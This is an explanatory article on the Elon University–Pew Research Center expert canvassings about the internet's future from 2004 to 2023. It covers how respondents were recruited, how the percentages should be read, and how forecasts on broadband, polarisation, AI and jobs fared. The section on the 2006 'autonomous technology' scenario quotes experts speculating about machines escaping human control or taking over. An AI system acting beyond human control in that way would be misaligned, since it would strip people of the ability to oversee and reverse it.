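# The Elon–Pew "Future of the Internet" canvassings, 2004 to 2023

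## How the series began, who took part and what its percentages mean

Between 2004 and 2023, Elon University and the Pew Research Center sent sixteen online questionnaires to invited experts, asking how digital technology would change life over the next ten years or more. The series was called "Future of the Internet" and later also "Future of Digital Life". Elon is a private university in central North Carolina. Pew is a nonpartisan, nonprofit organisation in Washington that publishes research on public attitudes and social trends. Janna Quitney Anderson and Lee Rainie led the series throughout. Anderson, a professor of communications at Elon, directed its Imagining the Internet Center and, according to Elon, was lead writer of all the joint reports. Rainie, a former managing editor of the newsweekly *U.S. News & World Report*, directed the Pew Internet Project, Pew's internet and technology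 team.

The early reports call each round a survey. Later ones use "canvassing", which is the better word because people were invited and chose whether to answer, and the results describe only those who did.

### From the telephone to the internet

The idea came from the book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). For it, the MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students studied official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing literature from around 1900 to see what effects experts of the time had expected the telephone to have on American life. Rainie wanted to do the same for the internet and took the proposal to Elon. Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* says he did this in 2000, while Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, the report on the first canvassing, says mid-2001.

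Constance Ledoux Book, an Elon faculty member who later became the university's president, and a group of undergraduates first searched the news database Lexis-Nexis and analysed several hundred predictions. In 2003 Pew paid more than $30,000 for a larger search led by Anderson. Sixty-five students in a media history class searched government documents, newsletters, conference proceedings and the business press for forecasts made between 1990 and 1995, when the Web and its first browsers appeared. Anderson then spent six months checking and cleaning their entries. The finished database holds more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people.

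The project turned from past predictions to living experts in 2004 when, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (the Elon centre's name since 2024), the futurist Bruce Sterling encouraged Rainie to ask people for new predictions. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* justifies this on the grounds that experts who had been so thoughtful about the future in the early 1990s should be just as insightful looking ahead from the present. However, people entered the database by making a public forecast, whether or not it came true. The core of the invitation list was therefore people with a habit of forecasting, who were not necessarily good at it.

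### Who received an invitation

*The Future of the Internet I* reports that Pew recruited participants in 2004 by emailing just under 1,000 people, starting with as many of the "200 Internet Figures" from the database project as it could reach. Each email contained a personal code and asked the recipient to pass the invitation on to friends or colleagues with interesting views, a method called snowball recruitment. These guests were to enter the code 700, and anyone without a code could enter 999.

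About 7% of the addresses failed, leaving some 930 people with a working invitation, but 1,286 people completed the questionnaire. Even if all 930 had answered, about 350 respondents, more than a quarter of the total, must have come through a forwarded invitation or answered without a code. A full response is unrealistic, and if a third of the invited people had answered, the others would have made up about three quarters of the sample. Pew pooled both groups in its final data.

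Pew also published a completion rate of 68%, which is 1,286 completions divided by 1,892 visits to the survey page. It defined completion loosely, as getting at least as far as Question 6 of 24. The 68% is not a response rate, because it covers only people who had already followed the link. Pew could not calculate a response rate because it had no way of counting everyone who received an invitation, including forwarded ones.

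For the 2006 round, Pew and Elon recruited respondents through the leadership mailing lists of technology organisations, including the Internet Society, a membership body; the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the Web; and ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Many of the less prominent respondents came from Pew's own email list. By the fourth round, the organisers were also recruiting through Twitter and Facebook, and the fifth round used the same channels, according to Pew Research Center. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) divided the fourth round's 895 respondents into 371 longtime experts who took part regularly and 524 others.

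The invitation lists then grew. Knight, in *Pew Online Canvassing Reveals Potential Impacts To Internet Use*, reports that the organisers sent more than 12,000 invitations for the 2014 round and that 2,551 people answered at least one of its eight questions. The organisers kept inviting the 1990–1995 forecasters and earlier respondents, and usually added specialists in the topic, such as experts on digital government for a question about democracy or people from virtual-reality companies for one about the metaverse.

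Inviting more people did not bring more answers. The 2,551 respondents in 2014 equal at most 21% of the people invited. The equivalent maximum is 14% in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (2017), just under 10% in Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), and 3% in Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes in Digital Life* (2023), where 305 people answered after more than 10,000 invitations. The true response rates are lower, because some respondents received the invitation from someone who forwarded it. The last rounds drew answers from a much smaller share of the people invited than the middle ones did, perhaps because of fatigue or because the questions demanded more writing.

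### Who answered

Many early respondents were internet veterans. About half of those in 2004 had been online before 1993, as had nearly half of those in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* (2008). In 2010, 11% had been active online since 1982 or earlier. Roughly a third of the 2004 group worked in universities and another third for companies or consulting firms. Later groups look more academic: 27% of respondents described themselves as professors or teachers in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Well-Being in a Tech-Saturated World* (2018), and 37% did in Pew Research Center's *Experts Say the 'New Normal' in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven* (2021). It is hard to tell how much of this is a real shift, because the occupations listed for 2006, 2008 and 2010 include research scientists but no professors or teachers.

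North Americans were a large majority of respondents throughout, making up about three quarters in 2006 and four fifths in 2008. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, gives 74% for the misinformation canvassing, and Pew's figures for seven later rounds range from 70% to 79%. These shares are uncertain, however. Only 272 of the 624 respondents to Pew Research Center's *The Metaverse in 2040* stated their region. When Pew asked about gender, in 2020 and 2022, 70% to 75% of those who answered were men.

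Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and the investor and writer Esther Dyson took part in both 2004 and 2020. The writers David Weinberger and Howard Rheingold are among the named respondents in both 2004 and 2023. Others stayed anonymous, including about half the respondents in each of the two canvassings whose reports came out in 2018. In the early rounds, respondents could sign some of their answers and leave others unsigned. Readers can consider the author's background when judging a signed comment, but the percentages count every respondent equally.

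### How the questions worked

In the first three canvassings, respondents read a scenario, a short description of a possible future, and agreed or disagreed with it. In 2004 they could also challenge the wording. The organisers took the scenarios from topics in the news, earlier respondents' answers and reports by forecasting bodies, and tried to balance "good", "bad" and "neutral" outcomes.

The 2010 round replaced single scenarios with ten "tension pairs". Each pair described two opposite outcomes on one theme, and respondents picked the one they thought more likely. This removed the bias toward agreeing with a plausible scenario, but it forced a choice on people who expected something in between. Anderson and Rainie warned respondents that "it is likely you will struggle with most or all of the choices".

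Later rounds mostly asked a direct question. Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020), for example, asked whether uses of technology would mostly strengthen, mostly weaken or not much change core aspects of democracy by 2030. The 2022 question on the metaverse, however, offered two opposed statements, much like a pair from 2010. The last joint canvassing moved furthest from asking respondents to vote. It had two open-ended questions and a closing one on whether the future respondents foresaw left them excited or concerned.

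In every format, respondents could add a written explanation of their choice, and these explanations fill most of each report. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, 342 of 540 respondents wrote one.

### The sixteen canvassings

The table follows the numbering in Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings*, which continues to a seventeenth round that Elon ran without Pew. Pew's numbering matches that list for the later rounds, but Elon's timeline of the centre numbers the metaverse study 15th instead of 14th. The sources also differ on how many reports and respondents there were. For the 2016 canvassing, the list has five reports and more than 1,500 respondents, while the timeline has six reports and more than 1,800 respondents. The sixth report belongs to the 2017 canvassing. For 2021, Pew Research Center counts 862 respondents and Elon University's *Survey XIII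 2021-2022* has 860.

| No. | Field dates | Respondents | Target year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sept. 20 – Nov. 1, 2004 | 1,286 | 2014 | Pew Research Center |
| II | Nov. 30, 2005 – April 4, 2006 | 742 | 2020 | Pew Research Center |
| III | Dec. 26, 2007 – March 3, 2008 | 1,196 | 2020 | Pew Research Center |
| IV | Dec. 2, 2009 – Jan. 11, 2010 | 895 | 2020 | Anderson and Rainie |
| V | Late 2011 | 1,021 | 2020 | Pew Research Center; Elon University |
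| VI | Reports published in 2014 | 2,551 | 2025 | Knight; Elon University |
| VII | Summer 2016 | More than 1,500 | About 2026 | Elon University |
| VIII | July 2 – Aug. 7, 2017 | 1,116 | About 2027 | Pew Research Center |
| IX | Dec. 11, 2017 – Jan. 15, 2018 | 1,150 | About 2028 | Pew Research Center |
| X | July 4 – Aug. 6, 2018 | 985 | 2030; also 50 years ahead | Pew Research Center; Elon University |
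| XI | July 3 – Aug. 5, 2019 | 979 | 2030 | Pew Research Center |
| XII | June 30 – July 27, 2020 | 915 | 2025; 2030 for AI ethics | Pew Research Center; Elon University |
| XIII | June 29 – Aug. 2, 2021 | 862 | 2035 | Pew Research Center |
| XIV | Feb. 11 – March 21, 2022 | 624 | 2040 | Pew Research Center |
| XV | June 29 – Aug. 8, 2022 | 540 | 2035 | Pew Research Center |
| XVI | Dec. 27, 2022 – Feb. 21, 2023 | 305 | 2035 | Pew Research Center |

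Some of the start and end dates are approximate. A second Pew document, Pew Research Center's *The Metaverse in 2040* (2022), gives February 6 as the opening date of round XIV, and Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report* (2023) gives June 28 to August 22 as the dates of round XV. Not all participants answered every question. For the 2016 round, for instance, Pew Research Center's *The Trust Train* (2017) draws on responses from 1,233 people.

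### Reading a percentage

Some percentages in the series are shares of all respondents, while others leave out people who didn't choose an answer, so it helps to check the base before comparing two figures. If 66% of all respondents agree with a prediction and 16% skip it, agreement among those who answered is 66 divided by 84, or 79%. The difference could be large in 2004, when someone who stopped after Question 6 still counted as a complete respondent. In 2010 Anderson and Rainie included nonrespondents in the 100%, but nonrespondents were only a few per cent. The two options in the 2018 question on artificial intelligence add up to 100% without the 25 people who chose neither.

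The percentages also show how many respondents chose an answer, not how likely they thought it was. If every respondent thinks an event is 55% likely, all of them may reasonably agree that it will happen, and the result is 100%. If two thirds put it at 55% and the rest at 45%, agreement is 67% while the average forecast is about 52%. The canvassings did not ask for probabilities, so readers cannot work them out from the results. Some choices expressed hopes rather than forecasts. Anderson and Rainie found that many people who chose the optimistic statement about control of the internet described it as a "hope". Twelve years later, Pew worded the positive answer on human agency as something that respondents "hope or expect".

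Scenarios that combined several claims also make the percentages harder to interpret. One 2004 prediction was that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust in society. Many respondents accepted the first half and disputed the second, a view that a plain "agree" or "disagree" cannot express. The 2008 mobile-phone scenario, as worded in Pew Research Center's news release, contains at least five claims: that by 2020 the phone is the primary internet connection, that it is the only one for most of the world's people, that it is fairly cheap, that most operators share universal standards, and that the poorer three quarters of humanity make up at least half of all internet users. If each claim had an 80% chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of all five coming true would be about a third. Yet 81% of respondents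 agreed with the scenario, presumably because many were endorsing its overall direction.

Comparing percentages from different years also requires caution. In 2018, 63% of respondents expected AI to leave most people better off by 2030; in 2022, 44% expected people to keep easy control of most decisions made with the help of technology. These figures don't show that experts soured on AI, because a person can be better off and have less control, and the two groups differed in size and membership. To measure a change of opinion, the organisers would have had to ask the same people the same question twice.

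### A complaint from 2006, and the organisers' answer

When the second report came out, the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink forwarded Pew's press release to nettime, a mailing list for internet criticism, and added a few scathing lines above it. Lovink (2006), in *Pew*, called the report "full of contradictions and yesterday's predictions". He complained that it ignored the internet's growing international dimension and that a "narrow group of wasp expertocracy" (white, Anglo-Saxon and Protestant) made the outcome predictable.

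Part of this criticism is unfair. The press release opens with a prediction about a low-cost global network and mentions doubts about whether it would reach under-served populations. Respondents also split almost evenly on whether greater transparency would be worth the loss of privacy. Pew lists Lovink himself as a participant in that canvassing and the next. His criticism of the group's make-up had some merit, and later rounds did little to address it. Most respondents lived in North America, and recruitment through technology organisations, Pew's contacts and friends of friends tends to reach people who already know one another's arguments.

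The organisers had already acknowledged much of this. The release that Lovink forwarded states that the survey was "self-selecting" and did not yield a representative sample. Anderson and Rainie add that no margin of error can be calculated and that the results apply only to the respondents. They also report that regular participants answered much like everyone else. This is mildly reassuring, although both groups reached the survey through the same two institutions and their networks.

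The organisers' main defence is that they wrote the scenarios to provoke reactions, without endorsing them, and regarded the written elaborations as the product and the votes as a prompt for writing. For that purpose an unrepresentative sample does less harm, because a good argument is no worse for coming from an unrepresentative person. But the reports often emphasised the votes. The 2010 report says its focus is not on respondents' choices between the paired statements, yet its cover states that experts "say the Internet will enhance our intelligence – not make us stupid", and its first finding is the percentage who chose that statement.

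## The first five surveys, 2004 to 2012, and how their forecasts turned out

### Predictions for 2014

In the first canvassing, in 2004, respondents judged fourteen predictions about the next ten years. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how much the internet would change eleven institutions and areas of life. News and publishing had the highest mean rating, at 8.46, and religion had the lowest, at 4.69.

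The most popular prediction was that at least one devastating attack would hit the information network or the country's power grid. 66% of respondents agreed and 11% disagreed, which Susannah Fox of Pew, who wrote the report with Anderson and Rainie, described as the closest the survey came to a consensus. Whether the prediction came true depends on the meaning of "devastating", which several respondents queried. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, thought the network was far too decentralised for anything like 24 hours without internet. If "devastating" meant an outage on that scale, the prediction failed, because no attack before the end of 2014 took the United States offline or blacked out the country. However, the computer security writer Simson Garfinkel said that devastating attacks were already happening roughly every six to twelve months, unless the question meant attacks that killed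 people. By his count, the prediction was already true when the survey was taken.

In the 2004 survey, 52% of respondents agreed that by 2014, 90% of Americans would go online from home, over networks dramatically faster than those of 2004. In February 2004, 34% of American adults had a fast connection at home or at work. Speeds did rise a great deal, but only about seven in ten adults had broadband at home by 2014, so the majority was wrong. One anonymous respondent had pointed out that 90% of Americans would first have to be online at all.

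Respondents did better on voting. Only 32% agreed that by 2014 security problems would be solved, Americans would cast more than half of their votes online, and turnout would be up. In that year's elections, internet voting was still rare and mostly for some military and overseas voters.

The prediction about politics cannot be judged right or wrong. The prediction was that most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out opposing views, and that this would polarise debate and make consensus difficult or impossible. Among respondents, 32% agreed, 37% disagreed and 13% challenged the prediction. American politics did become more polarised over the decade, but researchers still dispute how far the internet caused this and whether most users really avoid opposing views. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University wrote in 2004 that polarisation came from a clash of values and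 that the internet would merely encourage it. Someone who disagreed with the prediction for that reason may have been right, even though polarisation increased. Respondents worried more about the fringes than about ordinary users, with 48% expecting groups of political and religious zealots to grow as their members found one another online.

### 2006: autonomous technology as a problem

The second canvassing moved the target year to 2020 and offered 742 people seven scenarios. The most popular, with 58% agreement, was that some people who rejected modern technology would commit violence in protest against it. The third scenario carried the title "Autonomous technology is a problem" and was the first in the series about people losing control of machines. It joined four claims:

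- Intelligent agents and distributed control would completely remove direct human input from some key activities, such as surveillance, security and tracking.
- Technology beyond human control would create dangers and dependencies.
- People would not recognise these until it was impossible to reverse them.
- Change would keep accelerating along a "J-curve".

Intelligent agents are programs that can sense their surroundings, adapt and learn. Distributed control spreads the running of a system, such as a power grid, across many connected devices. Pew Research Center reported that 42% of respondents agreed with the scenario, 54% disagreed and 4% did not answer.

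Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society's board, disagreed, writing that until someone finds a way for a computer to stop people from pulling its power plug, "it will never be completely out of control". Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research similarly argued that humans can reverse any technical change as long as they control the police and other armed power, but he added that the reversal might take the form of a socioeconomic collapse. He conceded a lot by adding this, because a society that can get rid of a system only by collapsing depends on it in much the way the scenario describes.

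Baker's answer, pulling the plug, also works best for a single machine. Howard Rheingold, who writes about online communities, pointed to the power grid, which was already too complex for anyone to control predictably at all times and therefore failed now and then. He expected computer-controlled systems to be far more complex and interconnected in 15 years. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, thought that people were installing such systems faster than they were learning how one failure could set off others. Leigh Estabrook of the University of Illinois wrote that people always have control but often give it away, as when an airline agent blames the computer for refusing a request.

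Marc Rotenberg, who directed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the problem the greatest challenge of the early twenty-first century. "We are constructing architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control," he wrote.

Others found this far-fetched. The programmer and anti-censorship activist Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley and Google, thought it a great plot for science fiction and doubted that intelligent agents would take over anytime soon. Finkelstein had a point about forecasters' habits, though a prediction that has been made too early many times can still come true. The scenario could also come true without a takeover, if people came to depend on automated systems that they could no longer undo.

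Paul Saffo, director of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, expected something like a takeover some time after 2020. He thought the question was overly dramatic but the trend it described was correct. He feared that machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and "end up treating us as pets".

Many answers did not fit either "agree" or "disagree". Glenn Ricart, an Internet Society trustee, accepted that machines would take over surveillance almost entirely and that some people might die as a result, but he thought the damage could be reversed. Arent Greve, a professor at the Norwegian School of Economics, expected a milder version and put the probability of such systems at about 30%, though the survey had not asked for probabilities.

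Pew remarked that those who disagreed included many engineers and computer scientists, while many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers found parts of the scenario worth serious discussion. It gave no figures by profession. Part of the difference may come from how people read the question. Many of the engineers objected to the words "impossible to reverse", the strictest of the four claims, and a person can reject that claim and still worry about the others. Knowledge of the industry did not always reassure people. Elle Tracy, a consultant, agreed with the scenario only because she had seen programmers' pride in their code take priority over testing and real-world checks.

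Henry Potts of University College London gave one of the more modest warnings. He noted that stock traders' software had already had effects that nobody planned, though he did not fear killer robots. Another example soon followed on May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in a crash that automated trading made worse. Regulators responded with new rules for halting trading. That fits the view of another respondent, the consultant Sean Mead, who expected such accidents to lead to better safeguards, much as germs provoke an immune response.

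Bolder forecasts that gave a date did badly. Michael Dahan, a professor in Israel, expected every newborn in the industrialised countries to have a radio identification chip under the skin before 2020. As background to the scenario, Pew also cited Ian Pearson, a British Telecom futurologist who expected fully conscious robots with superhuman intelligence by 2020.

### 2008 to 2011: phones, Google and governments

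Respondents to the third canvassing, in 2007–08, were much more confident that devices would improve than that people would. Of all respondents, 81% agreed with the mobile-phone scenario, which combined five claims. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) reports 77% agreement among the 578 respondents whom the organisers classed as experts. A third of all respondents agreed that the internet would make people markedly more tolerant by 2020, and 55% disagreed. Matt Gallivan, an analyst at National Public Radio, compared the hope of greater tolerance to a belief that the Prius, a hybrid car, would reverse global warming. Don Heath, a former head of the Internet Society, expected more tolerance within like-minded groups and less between the extremes.

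The best-known question in the 2010 survey concerned a debate in *The Atlantic*. In 2008 the technology writer Nicholas Carr had asked there, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" He argued that easy searching and constant browsing had weakened his concentration and made him skim. He thought this was a serious loss because long, undistracted reading gives people room to form their own ideas. A year later the futurist Jamais Cascio replied that problems such as pandemics and the end of fossil fuels would force people to become smarter. He saw signs that technology was already strengthening "fluid intelligence", the ability to make sense of confusion and solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge.

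Respondents could agree either that internet use would have enhanced human intelligence by 2020 and Carr was wrong, or that it would not have done so, might even be lowering the IQs of heavy users, and Carr was right. Carr took part himself. Anderson and Rainie report that he felt "compelled to agree with myself", but added that he was worried about a shift from contemplative to "utilitarian" thinking, which average IQ scores measured poorly. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, defended skimming as a sensible first step when a topic has thousands of sources, to be combined with close reading. Andreas Kluth of *The Economist* compared search engines to calculators, which had made people worse at arithmetic and better at evaluating numbers.

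The 2010 report puts the majority against Carr at 76%. In December 2020 the organisers and Emily Vogels, a research associate at Pew, reviewed the early forecasts in *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), which gives 81%. Both figures are correct, since the 76% covers all 895 respondents and the 81% covers only the 371 longtime experts. They are easy to confuse because the 2010 overview calls the larger group "these experts" too. *Predicting the Internet* also uses the smaller expert group for the 2008 questions, where the difference is only one point.

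The fifth canvassing, in 2011, produced narrower majorities. Pew Research Center reports that 53% expected "big data", the analysis of very large data sets by people and machines, to be "a huge positive for society in nearly all respects" by 2020, while 39% expected "a big negative". Anderson and Rainie (2012) found that respondents hoped for higher productivity and more transparent organisations but worried about governments and companies holding "humanity's dashboard". Nobody could settle in 2020 whether society had gained in nearly all respects, so the result is more useful as a measure of respondents' attitudes than as a forecast.

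Another question was about technology firms from democratic countries. It was asked in the year when protesters who organised online helped to topple rulers in Tunisia and Egypt. In one scenario, such firms would have to follow international norms, and a Western telecoms company that blocked protesters' internet access for an authoritarian government would be penalised in other markets. In the other, firms would make their services less useful to dissidents and earn significant income by filtering them for authoritarian regimes. Pew Research Center (2012) described respondents as divided, with 51% choosing the first scenario and 39% the second. The 2020 review gives 34% for the second without explaining the difference.

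### The organisers' review of 2020

Vogels, Rainie and Anderson examined eight topics. The table shows the votes as they give them, and their assessments in brief.

| Forecast for 2020 | Canvassing | Vote | Assessment by Vogels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet enhances human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Complex; research supports parts of both sides |
| The internet greatly advances social tolerance | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Warnings of more division since then |
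| Technology firms must respect norms that protect citizens | 2011 | 51% agreed | Neither scenario came true |
| English displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Sceptics "somewhat accurate", with large caveats |
| Virtual reality makes people productive but addicts many; augmented reality is popular | 2005–06; 2007–08 | 56% agreed; 55% agreed | Not yet |
| Work and personal time merge, to people's benefit | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
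| Cheap mobile access for anyone, anywhere | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, but uneven use and prices |
| Institutions become more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |

Vogels and her co-authors headed their review with the claim that many forecasts were "on the mark", but they gave a clear "true" only to the merging of work and personal time. Even that is generous, because the scenario also said that knowledge workers would have given up the old boundaries willingly and that this would be good for people. In 2020 a pandemic sent many of them home to work, which is little evidence that they were willing or that the change was good for them.

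The evidence on the other topics is uneven. The tolerance scenario included measures by which it could be judged, among them less violence and fewer hate crimes. Vogels and her co-authors cited more than 1,000 hate groups in the United States in 2019 and worries about online echo chambers, but they did not check whether those measures had gone up or down. On language, they put English at about 45% of internet content in 2005 and 61% of websites in 2020. If those two figures are comparable at all, the English share grew. Neither figure shows whether English displaced other languages, since someone who reads English websites may well speak another language at home.

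Vogels and colleagues report from ITU data that about 93% of the world's population had at least 3G coverage, yet only 53.6% used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost $75.20 on average in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They credit Louis Nauges, a French technology consultant, with anticipating the mobile internet well. He was right that mobile devices would dominate, but he also forecast that most mobile networks would run at one gigabit per second or faster and that devices would store no applications. In 2020 typical mobile speeds were tens of megabits per second, and phones held many installed apps. Alejandro Pisanty of ICANN, whom they did not interview, more cautiously predicted in 2006 that at least 30% of the world's people would have little or no access.

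The review omits the 2008 mobile-phone scenario, perhaps the best early forecast in the series. Phones did become the main way to get online for much of the world, as the scenario predicted. The scenario also had a phone as the *only* internet connection for most of the world's people. That part was almost certainly wrong, because 53.6% of them were online, and more than nine in ten of those users would have needed to have no other connection.

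The interviews with nine earlier respondents are the most useful part of the review, especially Cascio's. He said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the main story of the 2010s. He and other futurists had seen the internet as a technology of the mind, but had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. They had thought of it as a way to find information, but people used it mainly to interact, and social media proved very good at provoking them. Cascio said that if Carr asked now whether Facebook was making people stupid, it would be hard to answer no. Carr, who was not a neutral judge of his own argument, said that later research broadly supported him.

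At least one respondent, Larry Press of California State University, anticipated this. He wrote in 2010 that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. The percentages don't reflect his prediction because the question didn't offer it as an option.

Two people wrote these verdicts on their own series, with one colleague from Pew. They chose the topics and gave no criteria for the choice. The review covers nine of the 33 questions about 2020 in the four canvassings. Most of the people they interviewed had made forecasts that they thought had held up. The summary also misdates two questions, assigning the one about English to 2011 and the one about responsive institutions to 2005–06, though the detailed sections date both correctly.

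The autonomous-technology scenario is among the 24 questions left out, although the introduction mentions that the organisers had asked whether humans could control technology. It would have been hard to score, because a danger that nobody recognises until it is too late could have existed in 2020 without anyone being able to identify it. Still, the interviews contain some evidence. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, said that algorithmic feeds had replaced most other software for online communities since 2008 and had helped to split people into separate realities. Carr said that once a technology is deeply embedded in a society, changing course becomes very difficult, if not impossible, and that the internet had reached this point. This is close to the claim of irreversibility that many engineers disputed in 2006. Baker could have replied that the companies could still switch off their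 feeds, but Estabrook had already answered that people often choose not to use the control they have.

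## Digital Life in 2025 and the reports on algorithms, 2014 to 2017

Pew and Elon ran the sixth canvassing between November 25, 2013 and January 13, 2014. They published the results during 2014 to mark 25 years since Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web. According to Elon University, there were eight reports, one of which the organisers did not make public.

### The web at 25

In Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025*, respondents expected the internet to become "like electricity", always there and seldom noticed, and most thought the overall results would be mainly positive. Tim Bray, a software engineer who worked on internet standards, expected ignorance and conspiracy theory to retreat to "dark corners" of public discussion. An anonymous antispam specialist made a more accurate prediction, that election campaigns would involve more dirty tricks on social media.

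Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014) reports that 65% of more than 1,400 respondents expected no significant new hindrances to getting and sharing content online by 2025. Some admitted that this was a hope. Paul Saffo predicted in 2014 that governments would get better at blocking unwelcome sites. For much of the world, the 35% who expected significant new hindrances were right. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and in 2025 Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, recorded the fifteenth consecutive yearly decline in global internet freedom.

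Elon University's *New Elon-Pew study predicts "killer apps" of the future* (2014) reports that 86% of respondents expected compelling new applications that would exploit much greater bandwidth in the United States. The most striking new application by 2025 was the AI chatbot, which sends mostly text over an ordinary connection and depends on computing power in data centres. Respondents were right to expect a compelling new application but mostly wrong to think greater bandwidth would make it possible.

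A majority also expected the Internet of Things (connected appliances, vehicles, wearables and sensors) to expand significantly, and it did. In the privacy report, 55% doubted that policymakers and companies would build a trusted, easy-to-use system of privacy rights by 2025. The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law at the end of that year.

### "AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs"

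Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, published in August 2014, was the first report in the series wholly about AI. Pew asked whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of 1,896 respondents, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Most of them knew the internet better than the labour market. When Pew asked for their main area of internet interest, 19% described themselves as research scientists, 8% as technology developers or administrators, and a third as "other".

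Many who answered "no" cited history. Vint Cerf wrote that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and that someone has to make and service the machines. John Markoff of *The New York Times* noted that 15 years earlier nobody would have foreseen search engine optimisation as a significant job category. He added that his real answer was "too hard to predict", which was not an option.

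Others pointed to the limits of machines. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, thought that machines could not do work that required thinking, creativity and problem-solving. David Clark of MIT did not expect autonomous devices to be truly autonomous within 12 years, and Jari Arkko, who chaired the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, thought that some of the technologies would take a long time to spread. Someone who voted "no" because 2025 was too soon could still expect AI to destroy more jobs than it created by 2040.

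Andrew Rens of the Shuttleworth Foundation argued that any country that wanted a competitive economy would keep most of its citizens employed, because businesses need customers who can pay. This argument is weak because a company that replaces its staff saves all their wages and loses only a tiny part of its sales. Each company can therefore gain by cutting jobs, even if they all lose when every company does it.

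The best replies from the "yes" side explained why history might not repeat itself. Tom Standage of *The Economist* wrote that earlier technological revolutions were slower and moved people from one kind of unskilled work to another, whereas AI also threatened skilled workers such as legal clerks. Mark Nall of NASA wrote that farm machinery had displaced farm workers but created factory jobs making the machines. He argued that robots and AI were versatile enough to affect many sectors at once, so displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

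Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected self-driving vehicles to bring the "immediate end" of taxi and truck drivers, and asked what people would be for "in a world that does not need their labor". He cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford for the claim that automation could affect up to half of all jobs. In 2013 they had estimated which jobs machines might become able to do over a decade or two, not how many would disappear by a given date.

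Justin Reich of Harvard expected badly paid, insecure work to replace middle-income jobs, though he was not sure that jobs would disappear. This could happen even if AI created as many jobs as it displaced, so the question did not cover his main worry.

Both camps thought schools were preparing students for the wrong economy. Some respondents also disputed that technology would determine the outcome. Seth Finkelstein, who had dismissed the 2006 scenario about autonomous technology as a bogeyman, wrote that whether automation eliminates jobs depends on political choices. Hal Varian expected robots to shorten the working week and leave the number of jobs about the same.

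### Jobs in 2025

Mass unemployment had not arrived by 2025. American employers had roughly 20 million more jobs than in January 2014. The unemployment rate had been 6.6% when the canvassing closed, and it stayed below 5% throughout 2025. The working week hardly changed, contrary to Varian's forecast.

These figures do not settle Pew's question, which covered only the jobs that AI and robots displaced or created. If AI and robots had displaced two million jobs and created one million, "yes" would be the correct answer even though total employment had grown by 20 million. Nobody has counted these jobs, which would require deciding, for example, whether robots "created" the warehouse jobs at an online retailer that uses them. Pew also did not specify a country.

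Research from 2025 suggests that the effects of AI were still small or confined to a few groups. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. The 52% were therefore probably right about 2025, though heavy job losses in later years would mean that the other 48% were wrong only about the timing.

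Many of the 52% were right for reasons that now look wrong. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University had predicted that people would "be surprised how limited" AI is. By 2025 people were using chatbots for everyday writing and programming, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Cerf was more accurate in predicting that Google search would become a dialogue, as was Judith Donath of Harvard, who expected that people online would often be unable to tell whether they were chatting with a person or a program.

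Automation of physical work went more slowly. Waymo's driverless cars carried paying passengers in several American cities in 2025, but the country still had millions of truck and taxi drivers. The social scientist danah boyd had expected most of the disruption to be in blue-collar work, whereas the exposed occupations in the Stanford study included software development and customer service.

### The cyberattack that 61% expected

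The question about cyberattacks was more precise than the 2004 forecast of a "devastating" attack. Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) asked whether, by 2025, a major attack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself". It defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or property loss, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of 1,642 respondents, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

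Those who said yes argued that essential services increasingly relied on the internet and that designers rarely put security first. Many thought major attacks had already happened, and cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Those who said no expected steady improvements in security, or thought fear of retaliation would restrain governments. Some suspected that people who stood to profit from fear were exaggerating the danger.

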